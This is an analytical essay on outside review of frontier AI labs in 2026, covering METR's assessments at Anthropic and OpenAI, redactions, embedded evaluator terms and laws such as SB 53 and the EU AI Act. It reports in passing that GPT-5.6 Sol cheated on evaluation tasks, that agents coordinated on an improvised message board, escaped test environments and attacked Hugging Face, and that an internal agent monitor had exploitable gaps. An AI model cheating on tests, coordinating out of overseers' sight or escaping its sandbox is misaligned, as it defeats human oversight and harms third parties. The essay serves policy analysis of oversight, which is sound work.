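Anthropic shows some signs of responding to review. In March METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the newer one. The August Risk Report describes a revised threshold for automated research, three months after METR criticized that section. METR may have prompted either change. Both are changes to documents, though, and a better argument for releasing a model does not change the model itself.

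### A factor of two

The wording of that threshold matters more than most because Anthropic's two remaining commitments to delay a model can apply when AI doubles the pace of AI progress. Whether the company reports a 1.9-fold or a 2.1-fold speed-up could therefore determine whether they apply.

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the overall speedup had exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

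The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it made a close call look settled. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further on her own blog, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

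Even if she is right, Anthropic would not have to delay anything unless its conditions about rivals were also met. Outsiders can now dispute whether Anthropic has reached its own threshold, which is real progress, but they can do little to impose consequences if it has.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

The November review drew on a much deeper study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This was an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access close to that of staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took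 no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

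Readers can check only part of this. The main public measure is a benchmark index on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so growth may have barely accelerated or nearly tripled in speed. METR had better evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research.

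METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders therefore know roughly what is missing, which puts them in a better position than readers of the WilmerHale or Covington summaries, but they still have to trust METR on the central finding.

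Two other details in Bot Mutiny's account bear on independence. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic before or during the work, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this conflict, and a colleague without it checked the person's work, which is about the best anyone could do after the fact. More troubling, Anthropic dropped one of METR's planned checks partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. That check was on how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe.

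Anthropic may have had a good reason, since the same experiment can serve both purposes and a crude split could mislead. But this part of the assessment came closest to judging management's priorities. OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face investigation had also kept outsiders away from management. At both companies, METR examined the technical evidence in depth, but the questions about executives were dropped.

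The assessment is not known to have changed any decision by Anthropic, so the verdict on that test is "cannot tell". According to Mowshowitz, it led many people to expect powerful AI sooner and caught the attention of the British Parliament. A review that mainly gives outsiders better information can be useful even if the company does nothing, provided that someone outside has the power to act on that information.

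### The request from Parliament

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. A week later Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused to give the committee either the unredacted report or the omitted information (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). She said the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

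The reason is decent but limited. If METR saw which methods were speeding Anthropic up and published them, competitors could copy them more easily, which would speed up the race Anthropic says it fears. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same argument, and Anthropic could have both motives.

But it is mainly a reason against publication. Parliamentary committees can receive evidence in private, and their members don't train AI models. The letter did not offer a confidential reading or explain why one would be unsafe. A leak is possible, and Anthropic might not trust politicians with its most valuable secrets, but it could have proposed a body used to handling secrets, such as the UK AI Security Institute. White wrote that Anthropic already works closely with the institute.

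A legislature with stronger powers might be able to compel a company to cooperate instead of asking it to. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees. A subpoena would apply regardless of how the company viewed the trade-off.

Anthropic had meanwhile improved the terms for later work. It announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), and named two more evaluators, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees got company equipment and access like that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' findings, and it can require redactions only within categories defined in advance. But it still decides what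 belongs in each category, so a broad enough category could let it redact as much as it could under its old right to redact anything non-public. The next METR report should show how much difference the new terms make.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 26 June 2026, METR published a short evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and noted that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

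Later events bore out that warning. Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. METR was nevertheless reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving inside the company and that OpenAI had shared those incidents, which suggested that OpenAI would catch worse behaviour too. The day after the post appeared, an alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' improvised message board, and the staff let the test continue. METR's conclusion was fair given what OpenAI had shown it, but METR had no way to observe how OpenAI's staff responded to alerts.

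Expectations rose after the Hugging Face attack. On 12 September, Altman pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Ten days later, OpenAI published seven principles for assessors, including that the company should have time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire.

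The outside evaluators have different jobs. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and sets its own priorities within the access it is given. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how good OpenAI's alignment tests are. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control and whether anyone would notice. Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and he is right that it is hard to count as oversight.

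The fullest terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table sets OpenAI's pilots beside METR's work at Anthropic.

| Term | METR at Anthropic, August to October | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Wide internal data on the pace of research | A selection of models, tests and records; Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | None for METR or Transluce; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
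| Redaction | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; Transluce and Apollo can report the effect |
| Disputes | Anthropic had the last word on redactions | Transluce can go to executives or directly to the Safety and Security Committee |
| Conflicts of interest | METR disclosed one and had a colleague check the work | Disclosures and cooling-off periods; OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff |

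The best idea in these agreements is Transluce's direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can complain to the committee without going through management, and the committee will receive its complete, unredacted findings. The directors have no known staff, so they could use those findings to check what OpenAI's own people tell them. They can also halt a release, which Transluce cannot. Anthropic could copy this by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust the full text of every METR report.

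Publication is a weaker point, because Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but may not publish any results about it. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model. If Transluce found the same tendencies in a similar model this winter, the committee would learn of it, but the public would not hear about it from Transluce.

Apollo's terms don't let OpenAI demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But an unusual rule bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of careless remarks, but it also restricts the publication of employees' warnings. After the dismissals in October, employees already had reasons to choose their words carefully.

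Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but thinks it clearly falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees that the access falls short, saying it is not comparable to "employee-level". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from many AI safety researchers. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027, so the gap may shrink.

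An earlier exercise shows that outsiders can find weaknesses even without full access. METR and Redwood spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities in it as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI reported that it had patched those that affected the working system, but as of Bot Mutiny's summary, METR had not verified this. As with the Australian control centres, someone has to go back and check that the fixes are in place.

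### Turning visits into audits

Evaluators currently negotiate each visit from scratch, and the company can decline the next one. Homewood and colleagues make one of two proposals for more regular outside review. They outline three versions of a compliance review, from minimalist to comprehensive, which differ in who does the review, what evidence they see and how much becomes public. A company could start with the least demanding version and adopt a more demanding one later.

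Brundage and colleagues want audits that also test whether the company's practices are good enough. They grade audits on four levels according to how much the auditors take on trust.

The 2026 reviews fit on this scale only roughly. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol belongs near the bottom, since METR had access only to a model, some answers to questions and the incidents OpenAI chose to share. Its eleven-week review at Anthropic looks more like the second level, where auditors gather direct evidence for months, but it covered one question rather than the company's overall safety. Nobody has reached the upper two levels, which are meant to catch deliberate deception.

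Homewood and colleagues accept that there are serious objections to outside review. It costs money, can damage a company's reputation, and gives more people the chance to leak secrets. The cost is a small problem for the largest developers, and a review would not be worth much if it could never damage the company's reputation. Homewood and colleagues think companies can reduce the risk of leaks by borrowing methods from other industries, such as having reviewers work on the company's premises and equipment, as Transluce will.

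A shortage of reviewers is the harder problem. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told a conference that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they are reviewing and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. The same few organisations work for several competing developers. METR can't do this work without access, and it has acknowledged that it might lose some access if it criticises redactions. If METR fell out with one large company, few teams could replace it.

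Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. METR has a desk and a login, but it lacks the examiners' independence and authority. Bank examiners work for a government agency that can order the bank to change, and the bank can't remove them. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. That proposal could narrow the difference.

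### What the law requires

Governments have moved faster to make companies hold reviews than to make them act on the findings. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, mostly concerns holding reviews. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before anyone has settled what they should audit against. The accord is voluntary, so a company doesn't break the law if it hires a weak auditor or ignores a strong one.

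California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, how they use those assessments in release decisions, and how they use outside evaluators. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, protect employees who raise serious concerns, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

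The act does impose a duty to act, because a developer has to comply with its own framework, but the developer writes that framework. The state can enforce a promise not to release a model until an outside reviewer agrees, but if the developer promises only that managers will consider the reviewer's opinion, they comply by considering it. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 uses the word "may" about seeking outside input, so the company can't easily violate that provision. The law could even encourage vagueness, since a developer can be fined for breaking any firm promise it makes. The employers Edelman studied had a similar freedom to decide what compliance with a vague law meant.

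The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce their systemic risks. So a company can't comply by doing a thorough review and then ignoring it. According to TNW's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

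It is disputed whether this covers what happens inside a laboratory. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems, and the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by Reuters. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption applies to such testing. If they are right, European regulators could act on a released chatbot but not on the agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test.

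| Source of the duty | What a company must review | What it must do about the findings | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Safety team and outside auditor by 31 December 2026 | Not yet clear; standards for controls due in January | None in law |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, under a published framework | Whatever its own framework promises | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risks of its most capable models | Reduce them | Fines and limits on market access |

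### After the harm is done

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A case like this depends on what OpenAI should have foreseen and what it did, not on whether it had a review process.

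In a lawsuit, internal reviews become evidence that can help or hurt the company. Records of careful testing help it show that it took reasonable care, but a record that staff found the agents' message board in June and let the test continue helps the other side. This gives companies a reason to act on warnings, but also a reason to write fewer of them down, and a lawyer might find the second easier to recommend. SB 53's duty to report incidents makes it a little harder to avoid keeping records.

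Suppose an outside auditor tells a developer that its monitoring misses half of the dangerous actions in a test, and the developer releases its next model anyway. The developer has kept its promise under the accord, because it hired the auditor. It has also complied with California law if its framework left the decision to management and it has not lied about the risk. In Europe, it would have to show that it had reduced the danger in some other way. If the model then hurt someone, a court might hold the auditor's warning against the developer, but only if the warning became known.

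A stricter law could forbid the release until the auditor was satisfied. But reviewers may become reluctant to report a finding if it automatically stops a product, and companies would have more reason to choose reviewers who never reach such a finding. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" shows that the wording of a finding can matter a great deal even when very little follows from it. OpenAI declared that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, even though it knew that its own rule called for a halt, so the prospect of a halt does not always prevent such a finding.

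Lawmakers could impose a more modest duty by requiring AI companies to reply to each of the auditor's findings, much as Emma Norris wants British public bodies to state which recommendations they accept and why they reject the rest. Companies would date each reply, send it to a regulator in full, and publish it with the dangerous details removed. Managers could still decide to release the model, but they would have to file their reasons first, and a regulator or a court could later compare those reasons with what happened. Short and Toffel found that factories kept their promises more often when regulators watched them closely, and a regulator could at least use the unanswered findings to decide where to look.
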